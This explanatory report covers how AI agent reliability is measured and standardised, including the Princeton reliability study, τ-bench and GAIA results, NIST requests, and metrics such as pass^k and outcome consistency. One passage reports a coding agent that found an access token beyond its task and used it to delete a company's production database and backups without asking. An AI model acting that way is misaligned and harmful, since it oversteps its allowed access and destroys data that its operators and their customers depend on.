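# Standard tests for the reliability of AI agents, and how government bodies could set them

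## What agent reliability is and what a test protocol fixes

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions with tools over several steps. For example, it can look up a booking, change it and then write to the customer. Agent reliability describes how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely an agent behaves, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. Engineers have worked on the reliability of aircraft and nuclear reactors for decades, but there is no agreed procedure for testing the reliability of AI agents. A buyer who hears that one agent is more reliable than another, or than its predecessor, can therefore seldom check the claim. In March 2026, researchers at Princeton University asked the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop such a procedure. NIST works on measurement and standards and does not regulate.

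### One refund request, five answers

An AI agent that handles an airline's customer service consists of a model and a scaffold. The model produces only text. The scaffold consists of the prompts, the tools, the memory and the loop that carries the model's instructions to the tools and the results back to the model. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) gives nearly the same definition: at least one generative AI model, plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools. If the airline rewrites the prompt or replaces a tool, it has in effect a different agent, and Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence from the old configuration may no longer be valid.

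A customer asks this agent for a refund on an order. The airline's testers make the same request five times, with the same booking and policy, and the agent approves the refund three times and refuses it twice. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the Princeton study behind the request to NIST, gives this invented example. Each attempt, from its start to its scored outcome, is a run. The request, booking data, rules and correct result together make up a task, and a benchmark is a collection of tasks.

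*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a real benchmark of this kind. Its 50 airline tasks use a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent gets 13 tools and a written airline policy. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see, and the script leaves only one correct outcome under the policy. In one task, the customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids that, so the agent has to refuse and propose cancelling and rebooking instead. When the conversation ends, the test harness (the software that gives the agent its tasks, runs it and scores it) checks whether the database matches what the correct outcome would have produced. It also checks that the agent's replies contained the information the customer needed. A run scores one if it passes both checks and zero otherwise. Accuracy is the share of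 runs that score one.

The airline's agent has an accuracy of 60% on this task if the policy allows the refund and 40% if the policy forbids it. In both cases, a customer cannot know which answer the agent will give, and neither can someone who sees only an average over many tasks.

Suppose two agents each score 60% on one run of a 100-task benchmark. The first always succeeds on the same 60 tasks and always fails on the other 40, while the second has a 60% chance of succeeding on any task each time. Over five runs, the first agent succeeds every time on 60 tasks. The second, if its runs are independent, would be expected to do so on only about eight (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078). An airline could use the first agent by identifying the 40 kinds of request it fails on and sending them to staff. It couldn't do this with the second agent, which can fail on any request.

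Actual agents fall between these extremes. Yao and colleagues also built a set of retail tasks, on which an agent running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of that year, succeeded about 61% of the time. Its chance of succeeding on a task in all eight runs was only about 25%. An agent that always solved the same 61% of tasks would have stayed at 61%, and one with a 61% chance on every task would have fallen to about 2%. So some of GPT-4o's failures were tied to particular tasks, and others varied from run to run. The model is long out of date, but the average alone wouldn't show this mix for a current model either.

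### Four properties behind the word

When people call a coworker reliable, they mean more than that the coworker is usually right. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan start from this comparison and arrive at four properties. They argue that the same four recur in aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and industrial process control.

The refund agent lacks consistency. A consistent agent reaches the same outcome in repeated runs under identical conditions, and takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money in each run.

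An agent is robust if it still reaches the correct outcome after changes that should not affect that outcome. For example, the customer might word the request differently, the flight database might return its fields in another order, or a tool might time out so that the agent has to try again.

An agent can also report how likely it is to have succeeded. Predictability is how useful that report is. Rabanser and colleagues describe a software team that lets a code-reviewing agent block changes whenever it is more than 85% confident that it has found a bug. If the agent is right only 55% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, it will have blocked dozens of sound changes.

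Safety here means only how often the agent breaks the rules of its job and how much harm follows when it does. It excludes deliberate attacks on the agent and the wider question of whether an AI system's goals match those of the people it serves. An accuracy score can completely miss safety failures, even in this narrow sense. For example, an airline agent may change a booking correctly but skip the identity check because the caller offered a booking reference. The next caller to do so could be a thief who guessed the reference. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own scoring, where an agent that issues a return without asking the customer to confirm it breaks the policy but can still score 1.

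These four properties are a working definition of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues say they are not redefining the term, and reliability engineers such as Pan and colleagues want reliability claims to state how failure is defined and under what operating conditions, and to be backed by documented evidence. Both groups agree, however, that average accuracy on a benchmark measures capability but does not establish reliability.

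### Two failures outside the laboratory

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider. This took nine seconds, according to the founder Jer Crane's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had been working on a routine task. According to Crane's posts, as reported in The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, it ran into a credential mismatch, found an access token stored elsewhere in the system and used it to run the deletion without asking anyone. Some rental firms could not find records for customers who were arriving to pick up their cars.

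Reports differ on how much data the company recovered. The Indian Express described a partial backup with significant gaps, while Geo News reported in *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* that the company recovered its data two days later. Nearly everything known about the case comes from Crane, who also blamed the infrastructure because nothing limited what the token could do. A reliability test of the agent would not have fixed the token's unlimited access. A table of success rates would count this run as one failure, the same as a reply in the wrong format.

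The second case is older and involves a chatbot that only gave information, so it falls just outside the definition of an agent, but it bears directly on refunds. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. The airline's actual policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, including the chatbot's, and ordered it to pay damages. An airline whose agent approves three refunds in five should therefore expect to be held responsible for the two it does not approve.

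### Benchmark, protocol, standard and threshold

Someone who calls for "a standard test" of agents may mean any of four things, and it matters which.

The benchmark is the set of tasks, and the protocol specifies how often to run each task, what to vary between runs and what to report. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, defines an evaluation protocol in *Best Practice* (2026) as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation", including the choice of items, the format of the prompts and the scoring. For a reliability test, the protocol also has to fix the number of runs and the conditions of each.

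Results from the same benchmark may not be comparable if the test protocols differ. Yao and colleagues published 50 airline tasks as part of τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of them, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. They ran each task five times, set the models' temperature (which controls randomness in the output) to zero wherever the model allowed it, and added runs with reworded instructions and with faults injected into the tools. Because of these differences, comparing the two groups' figures does not measure progress between 2024 and 2026.

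In this report, a standard is a protocol that a recognised body has adopted. Adoption means that two laboratories can follow the same text, and that a buyer can name that text in a contract and expect the seller to know what it requires. Adoption does not make the measurement itself any better.

The threshold is the result that counts as good enough for a given use. A protocol can't set it, because it depends on the consequences of a failure and on who is there to catch it. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone. It would also require higher consistency and safety scores from a chatbot that handles payments than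 from an internal research assistant. For agents that work unsupervised where failure could endanger critical infrastructure or the public, it says 99.9% to 99.999% will probably be necessary. That range is a judgement, and others could accept the same protocol and choose a different threshold. An agency without regulatory powers can therefore standardise the test and leave the threshold to the airline, hospital or regulator.

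### What the Princeton researchers asked for

In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now CAISSI) invited comments on the security of AI agents, with a deadline of 9 March. Five Princeton researchers, four of whom co-wrote the reliability study, responded on the last day. They first had to show that reliability was relevant to security. NIST had listed three kinds of risk: attacks, planted backdoors, and harm from models that nobody has tampered with. The researchers placed unreliable agents in the third group. An airline's agent that grants a refund in three of five identical cases is enforcing the airline's policy inconsistently, even though no attacker is involved. They added that New York City's government chatbot had given ten journalists different, and incorrect, answers to the same question.

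NIST had also asked where collaboration between government and the AI field was most urgent. The reply contained three requests.

The first request was for standard protocols. The researchers wrote that the field "lacks consensus on how to measure agent reliability beyond accuracy" and that NIST was well placed to develop common tests. They named three: running the same task repeatedly, perturbation testing (deliberately changing the wording, environment or infrastructure in ways that leave the correct outcome the same), and comparing an agent's stated confidence with its results. The request does not include the analysis of rule violations, the fourth part of their own method, but their conclusion lists it among the tools ready to standardise.

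Quality control of benchmarks came second. If an agent solves a task and reports high confidence but receives a zero because the answer key is wrong, it looks overconfident, which lowers its measured predictability as well as its score. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the 24 faulty airline tasks, predictability improved for almost all agents, while consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. A standard protocol would make results comparable, but it would not correct the errors caused by a faulty benchmark.

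The third request was for guidance by deployment context, such as healthcare, finance, customer service and software engineering. The researchers pointed to the Safety Integrity Levels used in industrial engineering, which set the permitted probability of a dangerous failure according to the severity of its consequences. This request comes closest of the three to asking for thresholds, but the researchers wanted a guide to which properties matter in which setting and proposed no figures for NIST to adopt.

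The researchers were recommending their own method, tested at that point on 14 models and two benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* supports their view that there is a gap. This notice, which invites comments on draft guidance, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". The same five researchers also responded to that draft in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (31 March 2026). They objected that the draft treated the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement of the protocol.

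## Why there is no agreed measure of reliability

Even if NIST made repeated runs a basic requirement, testers would still have to decide what to calculate from the results. Researchers have proposed several very different definitions of reliability. An agent that fails every task every time gets zero under one definition and a perfect score for consistent outcomes under another.

### Rival definitions

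The strictest simple definition of reliability requires success in every run. Yao and colleagues measure this on τ-bench with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task, averaged over the tasks. pass^k is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. pass@k suits a programmer who can generate five versions of a program and keep one that works, but not an airline that must process a refund correctly the first time.

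The pass^k metric mixes how often an agent succeeds with how much its results vary. A low value could come from an agent that occasionally succeeds on every task, or from one that can never do most of them. Like accuracy, pass^k counts all failures equally. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) builds on pass^k by also rewording the tasks and making the infrastructure fail, each at several levels of intensity. This adds a measure of robustness, but the benchmark's three dimensions do not include the agent's stated confidence or the harm its failures cause.

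METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. The same calculation with an 80% success rate gives a shorter horizon. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of the tasks that take a person two hours and on 80% of those that take 25 minutes. Someone who reads only the 50% figure will think the agent can handle two-hour tasks, although a user who needs it to succeed 80% of the time would have to keep to tasks about a fifth as long.

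The 80% horizon is therefore closer to a measure of reliability, but it is still an average, so it doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or could fail any task.

The Princeton study divides its four properties into twelve metrics. Four cover consistency (outcome, types of action, order of actions and use of resources), three cover robustness (faults, changes in the environment and rewording), three compare stated confidence with results, and two cover how often the agent breaks rules and how severe the violations are. An agent that always fails scores perfectly on outcome consistency but zero on pass^k. The study leaves out uptime and repair time, which depend more on the servers than on the agent.

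Reliability engineers have long defined reliability as how likely a system is to keep doing its job, with no failures, over a stated length of time and in stated operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet apply to agents. An agent can reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance the web pages, tools and instructions an agent will encounter, and its environment changes while it is in use. Rabanser and colleagues present their metrics as a first step towards the formal definition, and point out that software reliability engineering also began with counting defects.

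*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, addresses the same difficulty by narrowing the claim of reliability. It defines an agent as reliable if there is assurance that it will stay within intended bounds. Whoever deploys the agent has to state how independently it acts, where it operates, which actions it may take and which controls contain it. The claim applies to one deployment, not to a model, because the same product carries different risks with read-only access in a test environment than with access to live accounts.

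This reading suits a bank that has to answer for a particular agent. It is less useful to a buyer choosing between two models, since the two may be deployed with different bounds. Hsu and colleagues therefore provide for separate results under common reference conditions, which institutions could compare. They also include minimum performance levels in the claim, because an agent can stay within its bounds and still do its work badly.

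### How the Princeton study tested 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues published the final version of their study at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers tested them on the 26 verified airline tasks from τ-bench and the 165 validation tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. GAIA's questions require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and each has one short correct answer. People typically answer more than 90% correctly.

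Every agent attempted every task five times. The agents ran at a temperature of zero, except those using reasoning models, which do not let users set the temperature and so ran at their providers' defaults. Some variation remains even at zero, for example because a busy server groups requests differently, which changes small rounding errors.

GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. In a separate condition, each call to a tool or outside service had a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or server error. Another condition changed the format of data and the names in tool interfaces. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the records of the runs for broken rules.

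The table below shows results for three models from Princeton's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The results come from its *Benchmark* page for GAIA, its *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, and its τ-bench pages *GPT-5.2* and *Claude 3 Haiku*. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Overall reliability is the unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness, with safety reported separately.

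| Model and release | Benchmark | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | GAIA | 12.9% | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GAIA | 33.2% | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
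| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

### Small gains, unevenly spread

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of model releases brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, and overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87.

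Whether that counts as small depends partly on the scale. The lowest-scoring agent, Claude 3 Haiku, already scores 0.69, which leaves little room for improvement. The best agent is 0.13 short of a perfect score, less than half of Haiku's 0.31. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged in their account of the preprint that reliability could be improving more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly in absolute terms, and that a straight line through their data would reach 100% in three years. They do not expect this, because they predict that going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, though their data cannot show whether they are right.

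Outcome consistency remains weak. The 15 agents score between 0.55 and 0.87, on a scale where an agent that succeeds in four of five runs on a task gets 0.36 for that task. The preprint had reported a range of 30% to 75%. Part of the change comes from correcting the formula, after four outside readers noticed that the original gave zero to every task on which the runs did not all succeed or all fail. Agents are also less consistent in the order of their actions (0.58 to 0.78) than in the types of action they use (0.77 to 0.90).

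Smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. On GAIA, Princeton gives Claude 3 Haiku an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as three agents that answer 69% to 79% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5.5 gets 0.60. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more between runs. But Haiku answers only 12.9% of the questions correctly, and an agent that fails nearly every question gets a high consistency score because nearly all its runs end in failure. On consistency in the order of actions, which does not depend on whether the answer was right, Haiku's 0.55 is hardly better than GPT-5.5's 0.53. The comparison mainly shows that consistency scores need to be reported with accuracy, and it only weakly supports the idea that size itself causes variation.

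Twelve of the 15 agents keep at least 95% of their accuracy when tools time out or return errors. They cope less well with rewording, keeping between 66% and 100% of their accuracy on GAIA. Rewording does less damage on τ-bench, probably because only a few sequences of tool calls make sense there, whereas an agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question may start an entirely different web search.

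Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the observed success rate, has improved from 0.36 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.93 for the best agent. Discrimination, the ability of stated confidence to separate successes from failures, has improved less. Its scores range from 0.54 to 0.75, where chance would give 0.5, and the most accurate of the 15 agents scores lowest. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.81 to 0.88 while discrimination fell from 0.80 to 0.76. A user of such an agent can better estimate how many answers are wrong, but is no better able to tell which ones.

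Rule violations have become much rarer. On τ-bench, Princeton found that Claude 3 Haiku completed 36% of tasks without breaking a rule, while GPT-5.2 completed 95%. Wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation.

The researchers give several reasons for caution. Two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and each was paired with a single scaffold, so another scaffold could produce a different profile. A language model judged the rule violations, and its reliability is uncertain. The choice of metrics is partly subjective, although the team fixed the list before running the experiments. A temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in use, because the most accurate settings are sometimes more random. The exemption for reasoning models also means that their consistency scores come from different settings than those of the other models.

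### Why the field has not settled on one measure

Accuracy is convenient for developers and leaderboards because it gives a ranking and a clear target to improve. A developer who reports a stricter measure is at a disadvantage. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o scored 61% for success in a single run and 25% for success in all eight runs. A company that advertised the 25% would look worse than a competitor that advertised the 61%.

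Researchers who study agent reliability agree that single-run accuracy is the main measure used. Gupta writes that existing benchmarks for agents with tools primarily measure it, and Princeton's comment to NIST describes benchmark evaluations as focused "almost exclusively" on accuracy. Both descriptions come from people proposing an alternative, and neither gives the share of benchmarks or model reports that include repeated runs or error ranges.

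Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. Of its last eight entries, six rest on one pass through the benchmark and have no error range. The other two rest on two passes. One of these, an agent using the model DeepSeek R1, had an accuracy of 4.45% on one pass and 8.89% on the other. These are very weak agents, and a difference of a few tasks looks large when so few succeed, but a reader who saw only one pass could not tell that the score varied.

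Testers don't repeat every test because repetition is expensive. In the same entry, one pass cost about $35 and the other about $128. For the preprint of their reliability study, Rabanser and colleagues made 500 benchmark passes in total with 14 models, or about 18 per model on each benchmark. OpenAI and Google supplied free computing credits. Few buyers could repeat such a test on their own, and a developer who can afford it may prefer to spend the money on more benchmarks.

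Results also depend on the scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes an example. The leaderboard's team had published a result for Claude Opus 4.5 with their own scaffold. A week later, Nicholas Carlini told them that the same model did far better with a scaffold built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They checked his results and, after correcting some grading errors, declared the benchmark solved. If accuracy can change that much with the scaffold, there is little reason to expect consistency or robustness to stay the same, so a model's reliability score has no clear meaning unless the scaffold is reported with it.

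People also need different things from agents. An anonymous reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open reviews of research, points out that harm and rule violations matter far more in financial services than variation in computing costs, while the reverse may be true for a research assistant. No authority has settled on a measure for a whole industry either. According to Hsu and colleagues, guidance that US federal agencies issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI from the rules for managing model risk in banking.

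### Is reliability only capability under another name?

A model that always gives the right answer is also consistent, and it can correctly report full confidence in every answer. One could therefore expect models to become more reliable as they become more accurate, and see no need to measure reliability separately.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds for a perfect model, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that developers keep building harder benchmarks. Until agents are perfect, two with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are. Conversely, two agents in the study have the same overall reliability of 0.82 on GAIA, although one answers 76.2% of the questions correctly and the other 25.7%, so the score evidently measures something other than accuracy.

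The study's reliability measure is less independent of accuracy than the researchers claim. Their predictability score penalises the gap between an agent's stated confidence and the actual result. A hypothetical agent that reports 90% confidence on every task would score 0.35 if it succeeded on a fifth of its tasks and 0.83 if it succeeded on four fifths, although it would be no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the difference in overall reliability between the lowest and highest of the 15 agents, so part of the improvement in reliability that the study measures could be accuracy counted a second time.

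This makes the objection partly valid for the overall score, but not for the distinction itself. Discrimination does not automatically rise with accuracy, and the most accurate agent in the study has almost none. If anything, removing the effect of accuracy from the predictability score would make the gains in reliability look even smaller.

The objection could also become stronger as agents become more accurate. If an agent failed only once in 100,000 tasks, few users would care whether the failure was predictable. Rabanser and colleagues concede that very high accuracy would make reliability a non-issue. But they think high-stakes autonomous work requires accuracy of at least 99.9%, and they do not think agents built on language models are on course to reach it. The newest model they tested dates from May 2026, and the most accurate agent in the study still fails one task in five.

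### Should an agent always do the same thing?

Consistency is not always desirable. A writing assistant should not produce the same story every time, and a brainstorming tool should not keep returning the same ten ideas. Even on a task with one correct answer, an agent that can try several approaches may get past an obstacle that stops an agent with a fixed routine. During training, pushing a model too hard towards identical behaviour could keep it from finding better strategies.

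The Princeton researchers answer that users can give a metric less weight or leave it out. They suggest excluding consistency of actions where flexibility is useful, and treating it as a diagnostic instead of a requirement. That is reasonable for the actions an agent takes, but it hardly applies to outcomes in a task like the refund request, where the policy allows only one result and any variation is a mistake. A bank may still want an agent to take the same steps each time so that it can audit them, even if other steps would lead to the same result.

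But if users each choose their own weights, their overall scores can't be compared, and comparison is the reason for having a standard test. A protocol can avoid this by requiring testers to report each metric separately. Users can then ignore the metrics they don't need and still compare the rest.

### What one score hides

An average can hide serious failures, as Claude 3 Haiku's result on τ-bench shows. Its overall reliability is 0.70, not far below GPT-5.2's 0.81. Yet according to Princeton's page for the model, it fails four tasks in five, breaks a rule in nearly two thirds of them, and is on average more confident when it fails than when it succeeds. It gets 0.70 largely because its robustness is 0.98. Robustness here is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when conditions change, so an agent that rarely succeeds can still score highly if it succeeds about as often under the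 new conditions.

The rule violations do not lower the 0.70, because Rabanser and colleagues deliberately keep safety out of the average. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would have a high average, so they want users to treat safety as a condition the agent has to meet. Hsu and colleagues likewise do not allow a claim of reliability for an agent that fails a safety minimum, however good its average performance is. A buyer who looks only at "overall reliability" therefore learns nothing about safety.

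Averaging can also hide where a gain came from. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scores 0.07 higher than GPT-5.2 overall. Robustness rose by 0.17, mostly because GPT-5.2 handled faults badly, while consistency and predictability each rose by only 0.02. Princeton still says that GPT-5.5 is no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. The comparison may be with a version of GPT-5.2 that the study ran with more reasoning, but a reader can't tell from the statement alone.

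Weighting the metrics equally is also a choice, which users may not notice. The reviewer on PREreview asked for guidance on how to set the weights for different uses, and for a check on whether some metrics rise and fall together, in which case the average would count the same property twice. Averaging over benchmarks also hides the differences between them. GPT-5.5 has a combined consistency of 0.72, but it scores 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA.

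## Repeated runs: how many, and what to calculate from them

The Princeton researchers ran GPT-5.5 five times on each GAIA task and gave it an outcome consistency score of 0.60. With twenty runs per task, the same formula would probably have given about 0.53, even though the agent would have been just as consistent. A protocol therefore has to specify both the formula and the number of runs.

The earlier comparison of a steady agent with an erratic one is easiest to calculate if both average 50% accuracy on the same 100 tasks. Agent A, the steady one, always solves the same 50 tasks and fails the other 50. Agent B, the erratic one, has a 50% chance of solving each task in every run.

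### Why identical settings give different results

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and then draws one at random. At a temperature of zero it always takes the most probable token, so in theory two runs should be identical.

In practice, repeated runs can still differ because rounding errors change with the server's load. Adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last decimal place can decide which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice.

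In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) traced this in coding agents. They gave the same programming task twice to an agent running Qwen3-32B, an open model, at a temperature of zero. The two runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched the whole directory and succeeded. With another model, DeepSWE-preview, two runs typically diverged at the fifth token when the temperature was at its usual setting, and at the 56th when it was zero.

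An agent's surroundings also vary. Websites change, and tools respond slowly or reject requests. The simulated customer on τ-bench can also word the same request differently from run to run. The coding tasks have no simulated customer, so the figures from Bjarnason and colleagues don't include this source of variation.

The test harness can also add variation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) counted every attempt that took longer than 120 seconds as wrong, while Rabanser and colleagues allowed ten minutes for a GAIA task. A slow server could make an agent look inconsistent under the shorter limit but not the longer one. Testers who use a hosted model cannot remove all of this variation. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) fixed the agent versions and model names, but points out that a provider can change the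 software and the load behind a model's name at any time. A repeated-run test therefore measures the whole deployed system, which suits a buyer better than a researcher who wants to compare models alone.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At a temperature of zero, it would always get the first right and the second wrong. The test would then describe something like agent A, while people using the model at its normal temperature would get something closer to agent B. Accuracy can change as well. With the same scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. Bjarnason and colleagues also did not find less variation between runs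 at zero for any of their agents.

### At least once, or every time

If each task gets five runs, agent A has a pass@5 of 50% and a pass^5 of 50%, because it gets the same result every time it attempts a given task. Agent B succeeds at least once on 97% of tasks (1 − 0.5⁵) and every time on only 3% (0.5⁵). A programmer who needs only one working version should therefore prefer B, and an airline should prefer A.

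Sellers can also exploit the choice between the two measures. *SWE-rebench* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for coding agents, lists reporting pass@N as if it were pass@1 among the misleading practices it is meant to prevent. A seller who did this could advertise Agent B's score as 97%.

Testers who have made more than k runs can use all of them. If an agent succeeds in c of m runs on a task, the estimates for that task are:

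pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. The pass^k formula gives the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. For an agent with eight successes in ten runs, pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power would give 33%, and this method gives estimates that are too high on average. The formulas need at least k runs, so pass^8 can't be calculated from a five-run test.

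Bjarnason and colleagues calculated both measures on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests. DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run, 52.9% in at least one of five runs and 15.5% in all five. Devstral-2, a stronger model with a simpler scaffold, solved 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%, respectively.

### Consistency of outcomes, steps and costs

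Unlike pass^k, outcome consistency is meant to exclude how often an agent succeeds. If an agent's chance of success on a task is p, Rabanser and colleagues score that task (2p − 1)² and average the scores over the tasks. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if p is 0.5. Agent A gets 1 and agent B gets 0.

The score equals twice the chance that two randomly chosen runs of the same task have the same outcome, minus 1. B's runs agree half the time, so its score is 0.

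Trajectory consistency measures how similar an agent's steps are from run to run. One version compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The other compares the order of the actions. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose an airline's agent looks up the booking, checks the policy and issues a refund, and in the next run checks the policy before it looks up the booking. The first version gives 1 because both runs contain the same types of action. The second gives 0.33 because it takes two edits to match sequences of three actions. An auditor may care about the difference even if the customer gets the same refund.

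Resource consistency compares the time, money and model calls used in each run. The researchers divide each resource's standard deviation across runs by its mean, average these ratios, and take the exponential of the negative of that average. An average ratio of 0.5 gives a score of 0.61, and an average ratio of 1 gives 0.37. They count only successful runs, because failed runs may be short or long for other reasons. Outcomes, steps and resources each make up a third of the combined consistency score.

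### A score that falls as testers add runs

Nobody knows the true p, so testers estimate it with the share of runs that succeeded. On average, this makes inconsistent agents look more consistent than they are. In five runs, agent B cannot succeed exactly half the time, and it will occasionally succeed or fail all five times, so its expected score is 0.2 instead of 0. With twenty runs, its expected score is 0.05. In general, with K runs, the expected score is higher than the true score by (1 − true score)/K. Agent A scores 1 regardless of the number of runs.

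A protocol can prescribe one number of runs for everybody, or it can correct the score:

corrected score = (K × score − 1) / (K − 1)

The uncorrected formula in effect compares each run with itself as well as with the others, and a run always agrees with itself. The correction removes those self-comparisons. It changes the range of outcome consistency across the 15 agents in the Princeton results from 0.55–0.87 to about 0.44–0.84. The ranking stays the same because every agent had five runs, but without the correction, a comparison with somebody else's ten-run test would be wrong. A corrected score can be negative for a single task, so only the average across tasks is meaningful.

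Trajectory consistency already compares different runs in pairs, so it does not have this problem. The problem does affect resource consistency, because a few runs usually understate how much resource use varies.

### Consistency depends partly on accuracy

An agent that nearly always succeeds has little room to be inconsistent. At 95% accuracy, the lowest possible outcome consistency is (2 × 0.95 − 1)² = 0.81, which occurs when the agent has a 95% chance of success on every task. The minimum is also 0.81 at 5% accuracy, but it is 0 at 50% accuracy. A score of 0.85 is therefore close to the worst possible for an agent that is right 95% of the time, and very good for one that is right half the time. This means outcome consistency cannot be independent of raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics that way.

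One remedy is to calculate how far a score lies along the range from its minimum to 1. For tasks with only two outcomes, this gives the intraclass correlation, which statisticians have long used. It is the share of variation in the results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. Agent A has an intraclass correlation of 1, and agent B has 0.

On this scale, and after correction for the number of runs, Claude 3 Haiku's lead over GPT-5.5 on GAIA shrinks from 0.24 (0.84 against 0.60) to roughly 0.09 (0.55 against 0.46).

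Mustahsan and colleagues at the search company You.com propose reporting the within-task correlation next to accuracy. They ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times on each of GAIA's 165 validation questions. The correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. On the 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly with a correlation of 0.30, and GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly with a correlation of 0.63. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more capable.

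Outcome consistency, calculated from the same figures, reverses the order, at about 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for GPT-5. GPT-4o nearly always fails these questions, so two of its runs usually have the same outcome. But knowing the question doesn't help much in predicting its few successes. Users need outcome consistency to judge whether a second attempt will end like the first, and the correlation to judge whether the agent's failures are concentrated in particular tasks.

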